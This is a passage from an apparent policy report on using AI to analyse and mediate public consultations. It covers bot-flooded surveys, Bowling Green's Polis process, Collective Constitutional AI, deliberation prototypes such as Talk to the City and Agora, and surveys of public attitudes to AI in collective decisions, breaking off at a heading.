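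A report that lists arguments without counting them is harder to flood, because 90,000 copies of an argument would appear as one, but it doesn't show how common each view is. These bots left the comment boxes empty, so a tool that reads only comments would have ignored them. A language model could now fill the boxes with thousands of differently worded objections, and checks for duplicates would miss many of them. *What the bot?*, by Chappell, describes AI-powered bots among the respondents to another civic survey, about the future of Perth, Australia.

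Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Some mass responses also come from real people, who sign a text that a campaign group wrote. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns. Those people expressed a view, but their number partly reflects how well the campaigns were organised.

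A government that wants to know how many people hold a view should therefore survey a random sample, and use the open consultation to learn why people hold it. If the two results differ sharply, officials would have reason to check for bots or an organised campaign before publishing any percentages.

In the vaping consultation, the department also made some views visible but openly gave them no weight. It asked respondents about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed them. The department summarised these respondents' opinions but stated in the official report that it didn't consider them when it set policy, because an international treaty obliges the UK to protect health policy from the industry. Leaving the same people out of the summary without saying so would have had a similar effect on policy, but nobody would have known to object.

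### Bowling Green's million votes

In February and March 2025, Warren County, which surrounds Bowling Green, Kentucky, followed up the city's 2018 Polis discussion with a larger one. To plan for 2050, when it expects its population to have roughly doubled, the county asked residents what they wanted the area to become. According to the project's website, *What Could BG Be?*, 7,890 people took part, proposing nearly 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes.

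Volunteers screened out ideas that were offensive, off topic or repetitive. Google's Jigsaw unit then used its Sensemaker tools, which run on the company's Gemini models, to sort the ideas into topics and summarise where people agreed and differed. People cast the votes and the software only organised and described them, so a reader who doubted a summary could compare it with the votes.

Each of 2,370 ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of the people who voted on it. This is encouraging for a county in a divided country, but the average participant voted on only about 130 ideas, and the average idea received about 260 votes, or one from every 30 participants. An idea could therefore pass the 80 per cent mark without most participants having seen it. Participants were also anonymous volunteers, so the figures don't measure opinion across the whole county.

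The more serious problem for a planner is that residents could support a new park, better roads and more medical specialists without having to say which should come first. The county can't pay for 2,370 ideas at once, and the disagreements will start when it chooses. It could ask residents to divide a fixed budget among the most popular ideas, as the groups in the charity experiment did. The county used the results in its long-term planning, but the vote didn't require officials to adopt anything.

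Other American governments have tried similar tools. California's programme, Engaged California, first consulted the public on how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, lists it among programmes whose AI tools can organise thousands of contributions by theme and still preserve minority positions. He also argues that only AI can analyse comments on such a complicated subject at scale. But the Scottish officials analysed answers from more than 2,000 respondents with the help of software, which suggests that people can do more of this work than he allows. To learn whether minority positions survive, people need to check the labels, as they did in Scotland. Anthis and colleagues mention that the technology office in Washington, D.C., used Deliberation.io, a platform from researchers at MIT and Stanford,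 in 2025. Both programmes show that governments are willing to use these tools, but not that the tools represent people well.

### Public statements as training principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its models with a *constitution*, a list of written principles that the company normally chose itself. During training, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and those choices are used to train the final model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the public chose the principles.

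The researchers recruited a sample that resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region, but they also selected for some familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how the AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

The researchers turned these into principles in several steps:

1. They removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or repeated.
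2. They ranked the rest by Polis's group-informed consensus score, which favours statements that every opinion group supports. Polis had found two groups.
3. They kept the statements with high scores, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that".

Most statements had wide support, but the ranking excluded some of those that divided the two groups. One would have had the AI put the needs of marginalised communities first, and another would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out may be less even-handed than it seems, because the model still has to answer questions about welfare or policing. If the constitution doesn't cover a question, the answer depends on the model's other training, which the public had no part in.

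Merging similar statements was also an important decision because it changed how much influence each idea had. Training draws principles from the list at random, so an idea that appears five times has five times the influence. Merging stopped popular ideas from dominating through repetition, but it also removed a sign of how much people cared about them. The same choice arises with near-copies on a slate.

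The researchers estimated that the public's principles and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. Anthropic had taken many of its principles from existing documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's principles put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

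The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could. Of the cases in this section, only this one includes a comparison with what would have happened without public input.

| Test | Public constitution compared with the company's |
|---|---|
| Language understanding and mathematics | About the same |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as rated by people | About the same |
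| Social bias, in nine categories such as age and disability | Less biased in all nine |
| Political views reflected in answers | Similar |
| Contentious questions | More likely to reframe the subject positively than to refuse |

Public input therefore didn't make the model less capable, which was a reasonable worry at the time. The public's emphasis on impartiality may explain the lower bias, but the constitutions differed in so many ways that nobody can say which principle was responsible. The tests also didn't measure whether the model behaved as participants wanted. Measuring that would have required showing participants the model's answers, ideally including some on the subjects that had divided them.

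Anthropic treated the public model as research and didn't release it as a product. When it launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, respect for disability rights, to its own constitution. Participants influenced a widely used product, but the company decided which of their principles to adopt.

### Who could check the result, and who had to answer

The four consultations with the fullest records differ in what happened to minority views and in what participants could do about the result.

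| | Did minority views reach the decision-maker? | Could participants check the result? | Did anyone have to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Yes, because officials checked every answer | They could read the published analysis, but had no step for correcting labels | The government published a response |
| Vaping, UK | Yes, with percentages and reasons for both sides | They could read the report, but outsiders couldn't verify which responses were fraudulent | The government published a response |
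| Bowling Green | Yes, as lists of ideas and differences | They could compare the summaries with the votes | No duty to adopt any idea |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers saw them, but the model's principles left out divisive ones | Anyone could compare the published principles with the votes, but participants didn't approve the final text | No duty to adopt any principle |

The vaping report handled minority views well with fairly simple methods. For example, it gives the percentages who agreed (63.2 per cent) and disagreed (32.2 per cent) with raising the age for buying tobacco, along with each side's main reasons. A minister who read it would know how large the minority was and what it objected to. Older software grouped the individual comments by their wording, and at least two officials then decided what each group meant.

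None of the four consultations gave people a formal way to correct how the software had treated their contribution. Weinberg recommends showing participants how a system has categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes, and says that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fail to do this. Such a check would have been easy to add in Scotland, where each answer had only a few labels, and would have taken officials almost no time. Respondents could have caught some of the answers wrongly marked "No Reason Given".

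A wider collection of cases suggests that this gap is common. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 uses of AI in 22 countries, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) has published a short version. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts them into nine types:

- producing information
- making sense of comments
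- translation
- transcription
- virtual assistants
- moderation
- facilitation
- simulation
- the design of whole platforms

Many of these help people speak. For example, the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe used automatic translation to accept contributions in 24 languages, and the Swiss city of Lugano used speech recognition to collect about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles. None of the nine types is defined by letting people correct a system's description of them.

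The collection is a useful catalogue but weak evidence of what works. Its cases come from desk research, and the chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* warns that the findings don't generalise. Some of the benefits are organisers' own estimates, such as the 50 per cent of analysis time that Cambridge's consultation team believed it had saved. The chapter also misstates the size of the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, which had 200 participants. The figure it gives, 5,734, was the total for all the experiments.

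Two of the cases do make checking easier. After the first round of its 2024 consultation on design rules for northern neighbourhoods, Cambridge drafted five principles and asked residents to comment on them, so residents could challenge the draft while it could still change. In France, the council that hosted a citizens' convention on end-of-life care adopted a tool that answers questions about the convention and refers users to its videos and written records. The tool lets people find out what participants said, but it came too late to alter the convention's conclusions.

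Better software won't oblige a government to respond to a consultation. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, and the OECD accepts that AI can't repair the link between participation and decisions. A council can partly repair that link by promising, before a consultation opens, to publish a reply to each main argument and say what it changed as a result. The promise should cover arguments that few people made, because replying only to the most common themes would give the council no reason to look for the others.

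## Prototypes that keep disagreement visible and let people correct the result

Several research groups have built tools that supply what most of those consultations lacked, such as a way to trace a summary back to its sources or to dispute what software says about you. Beth Simone Noveck, who helped develop a course that teaches public servants to consult people with AI, proposes a standard for such tools in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). She argues that condensing thousands of comments always determines what an institution knows and what disappears from its view. Her standard has five parts:

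- *Fidelity*: the result matches what people actually said.
- *Plurality*: differences and disagreements survive.
- *Traceability*: a reader can get from the result back to the evidence.
- *Contestability*: the people represented can challenge it.
- *A link to decisions*: what officials hear has a clear connection to what they decide.

### Showing the people behind the numbers

A council that overrules some of its residents needs *losers' consent*, which means that people who didn't get the outcome they wanted still accept the decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* describes a system that Suyash Fulay and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built to encourage it:

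1. An AI interviewer talks with each person for about 45 minutes, by voice, about their life, their work and three policy topics.
2. Participants vote on a proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and give a reason.
3. They see a map with an avatar for each interviewee. A language model has placed the avatars from left to right by predicted support for the proposal, and up or down by how much relevant experience each person described. Participants can click on an avatar to hear clips of that person's recorded voice. Anyone who thinks the model has misplaced them can use a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?".
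4. The system asks them to visit three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and to guess how each would vote.
5. They see the decision.

The researchers tested this on 181 American workers in four groups: one got both the interview and the map, one got only the interview, one got only the map, and one got neither. Every participant saw a decision that went against their own vote. To make this believable, the researchers chose which avatars appeared, so that supporters and opponents of the $30 wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them.

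The table gives the map's effects in standard deviations. The right-hand column combines the published effect with the published interaction between map and interview.

| Outcome | Effect of the map without an interview | Effect of the map after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decisions and their legitimacy | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Understanding how the decisions came about | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to abide by them | 0.34 | 0.11 |
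| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Learning about other participants | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Respect for them | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Willingness to interact with them | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Curiosity about them | −0.10 | −0.04 |

Among people who hadn't done the interview, the map clearly raised trust and understanding. Its effects on willingness to abide by the decisions and on feeling heard were smaller and less certain (p = 0.06 for both). It didn't change people's views on the policies or make them more eager to engage with the others. Some wanted to continue the conversation, but one feared it wouldn't end well for either side. The map may therefore help people accept a decision without making them more willing to negotiate the next one.

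The right-hand column matters more for a real consultation, because the people on the map would have given interviews. Their trust barely rose, and Fulay and colleagues suggest this is because they felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. But each group had only 42 to 48 members, and the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately, which makes the estimated effects of the interview less reliable than those of the map.

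The experiment also shows how someone could misuse the map. One participant suspected that the vote percentages "were not real" until hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the researchers had arranged the majority. An official who controlled which avatars appeared could make an unfair decision look acceptable in the same way, so a council should let an outsider check the selection. It's also unclear what produced the trust, because people without the map learned little beyond the result. A page of written reasons from both sides might have worked as well as recorded voices.

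The design mainly serves pluralism. It does little for consensus, since the proposal is fixed and a majority decides. Several participants asked for a way to amend the proposal. The effect on agency is mixed. The model put people on the correct side of an issue 82 per cent of the time, so they need the control for disputing a placement, though the experiment didn't test that control separately. Participants have less control over which of their words others hear. The researchers told the model to prefer personal experiences and avoid statements that begin "I think" or "I feel". This gives people the chance to testify, as Lynn Sanders wanted, but those who rely on an argument may not have it heard. Some listeners dismissed lone anecdotes and had more respect for people who answered opposing points.

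### Reporting disagreement as a result

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers that can report that there is no agreement. The user supplies the stakeholders, or a language model proposes them, each with a demographic background and values. AI agents play the stakeholders, make proposals and object to one another's proposals. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The software links the arguments in a graph and accepts a proposal only if the agents have resolved the arguments against it. Separate modules then assess the proposals by different standards, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

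On the shopping street, an agent playing a trader might object that closure would block deliveries. If another agent offers to exempt deliveries before ten in the morning and the trader's agent accepts, that settles the dispute. If the trader's agent adds that the trader's customers drive, and neither side gives way, the council learns where the two positions conflict and whom each would hurt, which is more useful than a vague statement both agents could accept.

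The system still seeks consensus where possible. Its main drawback is a loss of agency, because no resident takes part. The result also depends on whether a language model happens to generate a reply to an objection. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that a group missing from the cast cannot appear later. They have run the system on past policy debates, using only web pages from before each debate ended, and have changed the scenarios to check that it wasn't just reproducing what happened. They don't give success rates for these runs, and they haven't yet tested the reports on officials.

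*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide who is in a simulated group and how it deliberates. If the user asks for a man from California, for example, the software picks a matching respondent from a national election survey and turns his demographics and political views into instructions for a language model agent. The user also decides which agents read which other agents' answers, and can give more weight to the people a policy would affect most.

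The user also chooses the rules of discussion. Some templates call for rational argument aimed at agreement, while others encourage emotion and personal stories and allow disagreement to remain. The Habermas Machine's designers made this choice for its participants, whereas anyone running Plurals can see and change the setting.

In three randomised experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared text from simulated focus groups with text a model wrote in response to a single request. Members of the intended audiences, such as liberals or conservatives, chose the focus group's version in 75 per cent of trials. The simulation can therefore help someone write text that appeals to an audience, but the experiments don't show that it reproduces the range of views within that audience. Campaigners could use it as easily as councils could, and one of the paper's examples is a housing group looking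 for the most effective way to promote a homeless shelter.

Simulated stakeholders aren't participants. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that their system's output is not a consultation with the population, and Ashkinaze and colleagues say that theirs isn't meant to replace human deliberation. This is easy to forget when a report quotes a simulated trader or disabled resident as if they had attended a meeting. A simulated trader's acceptance of a decision isn't evidence of whether real traders will accept it. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) point to the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the law was one of the most consequential moments. They doubt that a generated persona could have had the same effect. A council could reasonably use either tool before a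 consultation, to work out whom to invite and what to ask.

### Linking each claim to the comments behind it

Participants can check a summary more easily if they can see which responses support each sentence. Talk to the City, an open-source tool, shows this for summaries of interviews and open-ended survey answers. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) explains that a language model extracts claims from the responses, groups them into topics and subtopics, and attaches the quotations that support each claim. The tool's report also includes the number of people who discussed each topic and possible reasons for the main disagreements. A report on about 100 paragraph-length responses usually cost less than $10.

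In a first case study, the tool extracted 529 claims from interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. The check flagged 26 of them (4.91 per cent) as inaccurate, misfiled or fit for removal. After corrections, 15 had to be removed. The model had also used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. Across the reports produced by May 2024, up to 10 per cent of the extracted opinions were redundant or in the wrong category.

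These error rates cover only claims that appeared in a report. The links can't show what the model missed, and neither can the citations that Small and colleagues suggested. The tool could fix this by sending each respondent a list of the claims that cite them. Anyone who received an empty list would know that the report had left them out.

The links support pluralism by keeping the original words accessible, and they let participants check the result. But organisers have much more control than participants. They can edit the model's instructions, set the number of topics and suggest the main themes, although the tool is supposed to help leaders avoid imposing their own framing. The process also does little to build consensus because, as the AI Objectives Institute acknowledges, it lacks the back-and-forth that can help people reach common ground.

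VoicesView does something similar for council meetings. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, built it for Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle. A user picks an issue such as housing, and the tool finds ten comments that residents made in person, summarises them, and links every statement to the transcript and the matching moment in the video. The researchers surveyed 72 residents before and after they used it:

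| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a question about how council meetings work correctly | 53% | 74% |
| Agreed that commenters advocate for issues they care about | 49% | 62% |
| Agreed that local government hears their own voice | 28% | 46% |

The first result is encouraging, but the last is less so, because using the tool had given these residents no new influence over their council. They may have concluded that other people were making their case for them, which is partly reasonable. But Yan and colleagues note that people who speak at such meetings are more likely than their neighbours to be older, white, male and homeowners. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use the tool, so we can't tell how much of the change came from answering the same survey twice.

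A link helps a reader find a mistake but not correct it. Cambridge's editable summaries let people correct the record of their own comment. A 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, applied the same idea to group discussion. According to Chwalisz and colleagues, its members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. The group could use these summaries as a starting point and revise them together.

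Each person can have the final say on her own comment, but a group summary needs a rule for when two members want opposite changes to the same sentence. Printing both versions respects both members' wishes and shows the disagreement, but leaves the group without a single agreed text. Corrections also depend on people making the effort, and few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. Asking people to confirm one short summary when they submit a comment, as Cambridge does, is probably the easiest way to get them to check.

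### Training people to find agreement themselves

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) use AI to help people practise writing a compromise instead of writing one for them. Their tool draws on voice interviews with 90 people, similar to the interviews in Fulay's study. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can click on a predicted opponent, hear about a minute of that person's recorded experiences and reasons, revise the draft and see whose predicted position changes. For example, a user might add state-specific rules to a minimum wage proposal, see that the model now predicts support from several opponents, and find out why.

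In a randomised study, 44 university students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers before foreign ones. All of them could see how predicted support changed, but only the treatment group could hear from the people behind the predictions. That group reported understanding other perspectives better, and its proposals acknowledged more viewpoints. These results are promising, but the study was small, included only students, and relied partly on self-reports.

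Agora is designed to promote consensus, and a person does the writing. Volpe's worry about a machine that searches for pleasing words still partly applies, because a leaderboard and a $50 bonus rewarded students for finding such words themselves. Ravi and colleagues also scored the proposals for specificity, a sensible check against winning support with platitudes.

The interviewees lose the most agency. The model's predictions were 82 per cent accurate on proposals the interviewees had voted on, but nobody knows how accurate they are on the students' new drafts. The software selects new clips for every draft to explain each predicted view, so it could use a woman's real voice to explain an opinion she doesn't hold about a proposal she has never seen. Students may also learn how to change the model's predictions rather than how to persuade people.

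Chwalisz and colleagues make a broader argument for leaving some of the work to people. They value citizens' assemblies partly because members practise abilities that democracy needs, such as weighing evidence, tolerating conflict and reaching a shared judgment. They call these abilities "deliberative muscles", and ask whether people can still deliberate well when the tool is gone. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, but other tools leave their users less capable. The paper sorts tasks by what automating them would cost:

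| Task | What participants lose if AI does it | When to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, translation, captions, scheduling | Almost nothing | Freely |
| A first summary, or a shortlist of questions for experts | Some practice | When time or numbers require it, if participants can then question the result |
| Making sense of the discussion, facilitating it, facing other people's emotions | The activity that makes it deliberation | With great caution, if at all |

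One facilitator called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", though it looks like clerical work. Others have noticed that participants lose energy when AI takes it over. Chwalisz and colleagues also doubt that the Habermas Machine's process counts as deliberation, because its users never meet. Much of their evidence is practitioners' experience, but they also cite an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading did worse once the help stopped. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't tested most deliberation tools this way, so they have to reason from how the tools work.

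The argument is strongest for a group like the one in Esch-sur-Alzette, where 40 people had time to discuss their own ideas. It applies much less to Greenwich's consultation, where software did sorting that planners would otherwise have done, so the planners lost practice but the 600 respondents did not. Having people do these tasks also limits how many can take part, which is the main reason Enríquez and colleagues want AI in deliberation.

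Even a tool that only asks questions can influence the answers. Chwalisz and colleagues recommend Cartographer, which assembly members in Japan have used to work out their own views before a group discussion. One of its developers, Shutaro Aoyama, warns that such a tool can compose a coherent position for someone and present it as that person's own, which he calls "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). Researchers also need to test Agora's lasting effects, and could do so by asking its users to write a compromise on a new issue a month later, without the software.

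### Checking the designs against the standard

| Design | Fidelity | Plurality | Traceability | Contestability | Link to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map with recorded voices | Real voices, but predicted positions | Yes, across the range of support | To clips and transcripts | People can dispute their own placement | None, because the outcomes were staged |
| KITA AI and Plurals | No participants whose words it could match | Yes, among the simulated people | Only to what AI agents wrote | None for the people portrayed | Not yet shown |
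| Talk to the City | About 5% of claims flagged in one test | Topics, quotations and disagreements | To quotations | Participants can read the report but have no built-in way to revise it | Up to the organiser |
| VoicesView | Real comments and video | Ten comments per search | To the moment in the video | Readers can check it, but speakers can't amend it | Speakers addressed the council, but the tool adds no duty to reply |
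| Agora | Real voices, but predicted positions | Yes, across the range of support | To clips | None for interviewees | None, because it is a training exercise |

None of the designs meets all five parts. Some gaps would be easy to fill, for example by adding Cambridge's editable summaries to Talk to the City. But traceability can conflict with privacy, since a recorded voice can identify the speaker, and formerly incarcerated people may have good reason to avoid being identified. Fulay and colleagues suggest disguising voices while preserving their tone.

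Reboot Democracy's standard is a better guide for a council than participants' satisfaction. People trusted a staged majority more once they had seen the map, and VoicesView's users felt heard by their council although it had done nothing new. Neither feeling shows that a process is accurate or affects decisions. An outsider can check whether a summary's links work and whether participants can correct it.

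But the standard doesn't mention consensus. Like a slate, a report could meet every part of it and still leave the council without a single position to act on.

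## Surveys of what people want AI to do in collective decisions

A council could meet every part of Reboot Democracy's standard and still find that residents stay away because they don't want software involved. It can check surveys for this objection before it buys anything. Surveys also show which tasks people would give to AI, although most respondents have never used an AI system in a public decision.

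### Help with a decision, or a decision made for you

The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic collect public principles for a chatbot, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries such questions in 2026. Participants answered online and voted on one another's ideas.

| What AI would do | Response |
|---|---|
| Send a personal report on how a community decision would affect their household | 77.2% would be more likely to take part |
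| Help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% would most like decisions handled this way |
| Find common ground | 38.0% would use it "whenever it might be useful" |
| Apply existing rules to reach a quick answer | 33.0% prefer this to a longer in-person meeting |
| Write their arguments for them | 30.6% would be comfortable |
| Represent their arguments | 26.6% would be comfortable |
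| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% would allow it |
| Attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% would be comfortable |
| Decide on their behalf | 3.7% would most like decisions handled this way |

The questions took different forms, so small gaps between rows mean little, but support clearly falls as AI moves from informing people to replacing them. In the two rows that matter most for AI mediators, many more people would let AI look for common ground than would base policy on what it finds. That fits a mediator like the Habermas Machine, whose statements are only proposals.

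Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Doubts about accuracy therefore don't explain their resistance. One widely shared explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes the choice as "democratic surrender" or "democratic empowerment". These labels are loaded, and some of the results don't fit them. Much of the objection is to handing over decisions at all, since only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them. The project also counts the 33 per cent who preferred a quick answer from AI as supporters of assistance, but an AI that applies the rules and reaches the answer has made the decision. Support for letting AI decide therefore looks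 about nine times as high when the alternative is a long meeting.

More people chose AI help than human help in all four areas for which the project gives figures, with leads ranging from 11 percentage points for local services to 20 for spending local taxes. The popularity of the household report is weaker evidence of a preference for AI, because the project gives no figure for the same report from a council officer. Participants mostly explained that they needed information before they could make a reasonable decision, and an officer could supply that too. The project counts translating and summarising as forms of help, but gives no separate figures for these.

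The sample was far from typical of the world's population. The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. The project warns that the exercise isn't a nationally representative poll. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises one-way surveys that take questions out of context and serve mainly to justify new technology, and lists earlier work by the project among its examples. The project answers part of that criticism by letting participants vote on one another's ideas, though specialists in AI and democracy helped to shape the questions.

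Surveys of Americans find a similar division between using AI and letting it decide. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, but that people are much less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI on 45 uses in everyday life and work. Many would let AI do most of a task as long as a person kept oversight or the final say. An earlier post by the Collective Intelligence Project, *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, concludes that people may accept agents acting for them if human judgment, transparency and a way to put things right remain.

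### The penalty for AI in Germany

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether AI would keep people away from online discussions, which asking them what they would like doesn't show. The polling company Ipsos chose 1,850 German adults to match the population by age, gender, region and education. In February 2025, each person read six short descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, drawn at random from a list of 12. Three descriptions gave the task to AI and three gave it to humans, with almost the same wording. For example, either "AI tools" or "human moderators" could summarise contributions to help participants get an overview.

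After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated its likely quality, using statements such as "I trust this process". With human facilitators, 47.4 per cent were willing to take part, compared with 40.0 per cent with AI. The share who expected good quality fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an *AI penalty*. The average drop in willingness was 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. That is small for any one person, but an organiser who used AI could lose roughly a sixth of the people who would otherwise be interested.

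Respondents most disliked the use of AI to summarise, highlight and structure arguments and to combine opinions, which are the tasks consultations most often use it for. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones.

The penalty varied with people's attitudes to AI, but not with their general attitudes to technology. It was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who expected it to benefit society or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. Perceived risk had the strongest effect. On the published figures, the penalty would disappear for someone who rated AI's risks about 2.3 points below average on the 7-point scale. Experience with AI mattered much less. The penalty would still be about 0.17 points for people who used AI "very often" but were average in other respects.

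Among the 761 people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-facilitated session, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred human contact. A language model sorted these answers, and models sorted the comments on the US food-benefits rule quite differently from one another, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

Each respondent saw both kinds of facilitator, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. No description combined the two, although Scotland did so by having officials check the software's labels. Respondents also only imagined a discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest sending real invitations and counting how many people accept, which would be a much better test.

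If the penalty does affect who turns up, people who distrust AI will be disproportionately likely to stay away. This could matter little in a discussion about a bypass, but a consultation about whether the council should use AI would lose some of the people whose objections the council needs to hear.

### Disapproving but still willing

A later experiment by the same researchers suggests that people can disapprove of AI without refusing to take part. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that opposed their view on that issue and offered a conversation with either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The table shows how answers on a 7-point scale changed when the description named a chatbot instead of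 a human.

| | United States | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Wish to avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 |

A conversation with a political opponent's campaign is very different from a discussion among citizens, so this isn't a replication of the German study. But the margins of error rule out a drop in willingness as large as Germany's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute this to the importance of the issues. Another reason may be that each person read only one description and so had nothing to compare it with. For a council, the result suggests that good attendance wouldn't prove that residents approved of the software, and that using it could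 damage their opinion of the council.

In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted relatively well to the chatbot when asked about taking part. The American result was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. An AI facilitator might therefore attract some people who dislike arguing with strangers, even as it puts others off.

The purpose of the conversation affected people's sense of freedom more than the use of AI did. When the campaign openly aimed to change their minds, the perceived threat to their freedom rose by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the UK. People might therefore react differently to an AI mediator that offers to summarise their views than to one that offers to bring them to agreement, although nobody in this experiment judged a mediator.

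### How the description of AI changes the answer

Many people have no settled opinion about AI in government. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that most people in OECD countries are sceptical of it, but that many gave neutral or "don't know" answers, probably because they lack information or experience.

Respondents may also be thinking of different things. The secondraven newsletter's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked about the benefits and drawbacks of "products and services using artificial intelligence" and found people almost evenly split, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. Interviews with 500 adults suggested that people had different kinds of AI in mind. Similarly, trusting a chatbot's answers is different from wanting it to govern. CleanTechnica's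 *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) quotes the Collective Intelligence Project as saying that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but in the 69-country survey only 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

British research on Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, shows how much a specific description can change survey results. Kathy Peach, who directs work on collective intelligence at the innovation foundation Nesta, says Opinium polled 2,050 UK adults for Nesta in November 2025. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and shouldn't be used in the public sector, and that 40 per cent trusted public bodies to use it responsibly.

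A few months earlier, Nesta had brought together 144 people in 18 small groups to learn about Consult and discuss its benefits and risks. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that 60 per cent ended up positive about the tool and 18 per cent negative. Participants liked that it did a limited job under human supervision and made no decisions. When they could choose up to three safeguards, 85 per cent chose human oversight.

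The sample is unlikely to explain this difference. In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), only 34 per cent of the 144 participants trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly at the start, no higher than in the national poll. By the end, 45 per cent did. Participants learned about the tool but didn't have to analyse a consultation with it, so they hadn't gained experience of using it either. The specific description and the discussion are likelier causes, though the study can't separate their effects. Nesta also ran the study with the tool's developers, and one-sided information could have had a similar effect.

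However, only 42 per cent of participants were comfortable with the level of risk, and more than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model. Participants wanted more human checking on sensitive and local subjects. Nesta says that the developers should seek public approval again if officials stop verifying and approving the themes. Under the government's plan to stop checking every answer, officials would still verify and approve the themes. But the plan removes some of the checking that participants valued, so officials shouldn't cite the 60 per cent as support for it.

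Some participants worried that telling the public about the use of AI would discourage people from responding. The German results suggest they could be right. Nesta still advises departments to disclose their use of AI, and to monitor how many people respond and how varied they are. Not disclosing it might protect the response rate, but it would prevent people from opting out.

### People who have tried the systems

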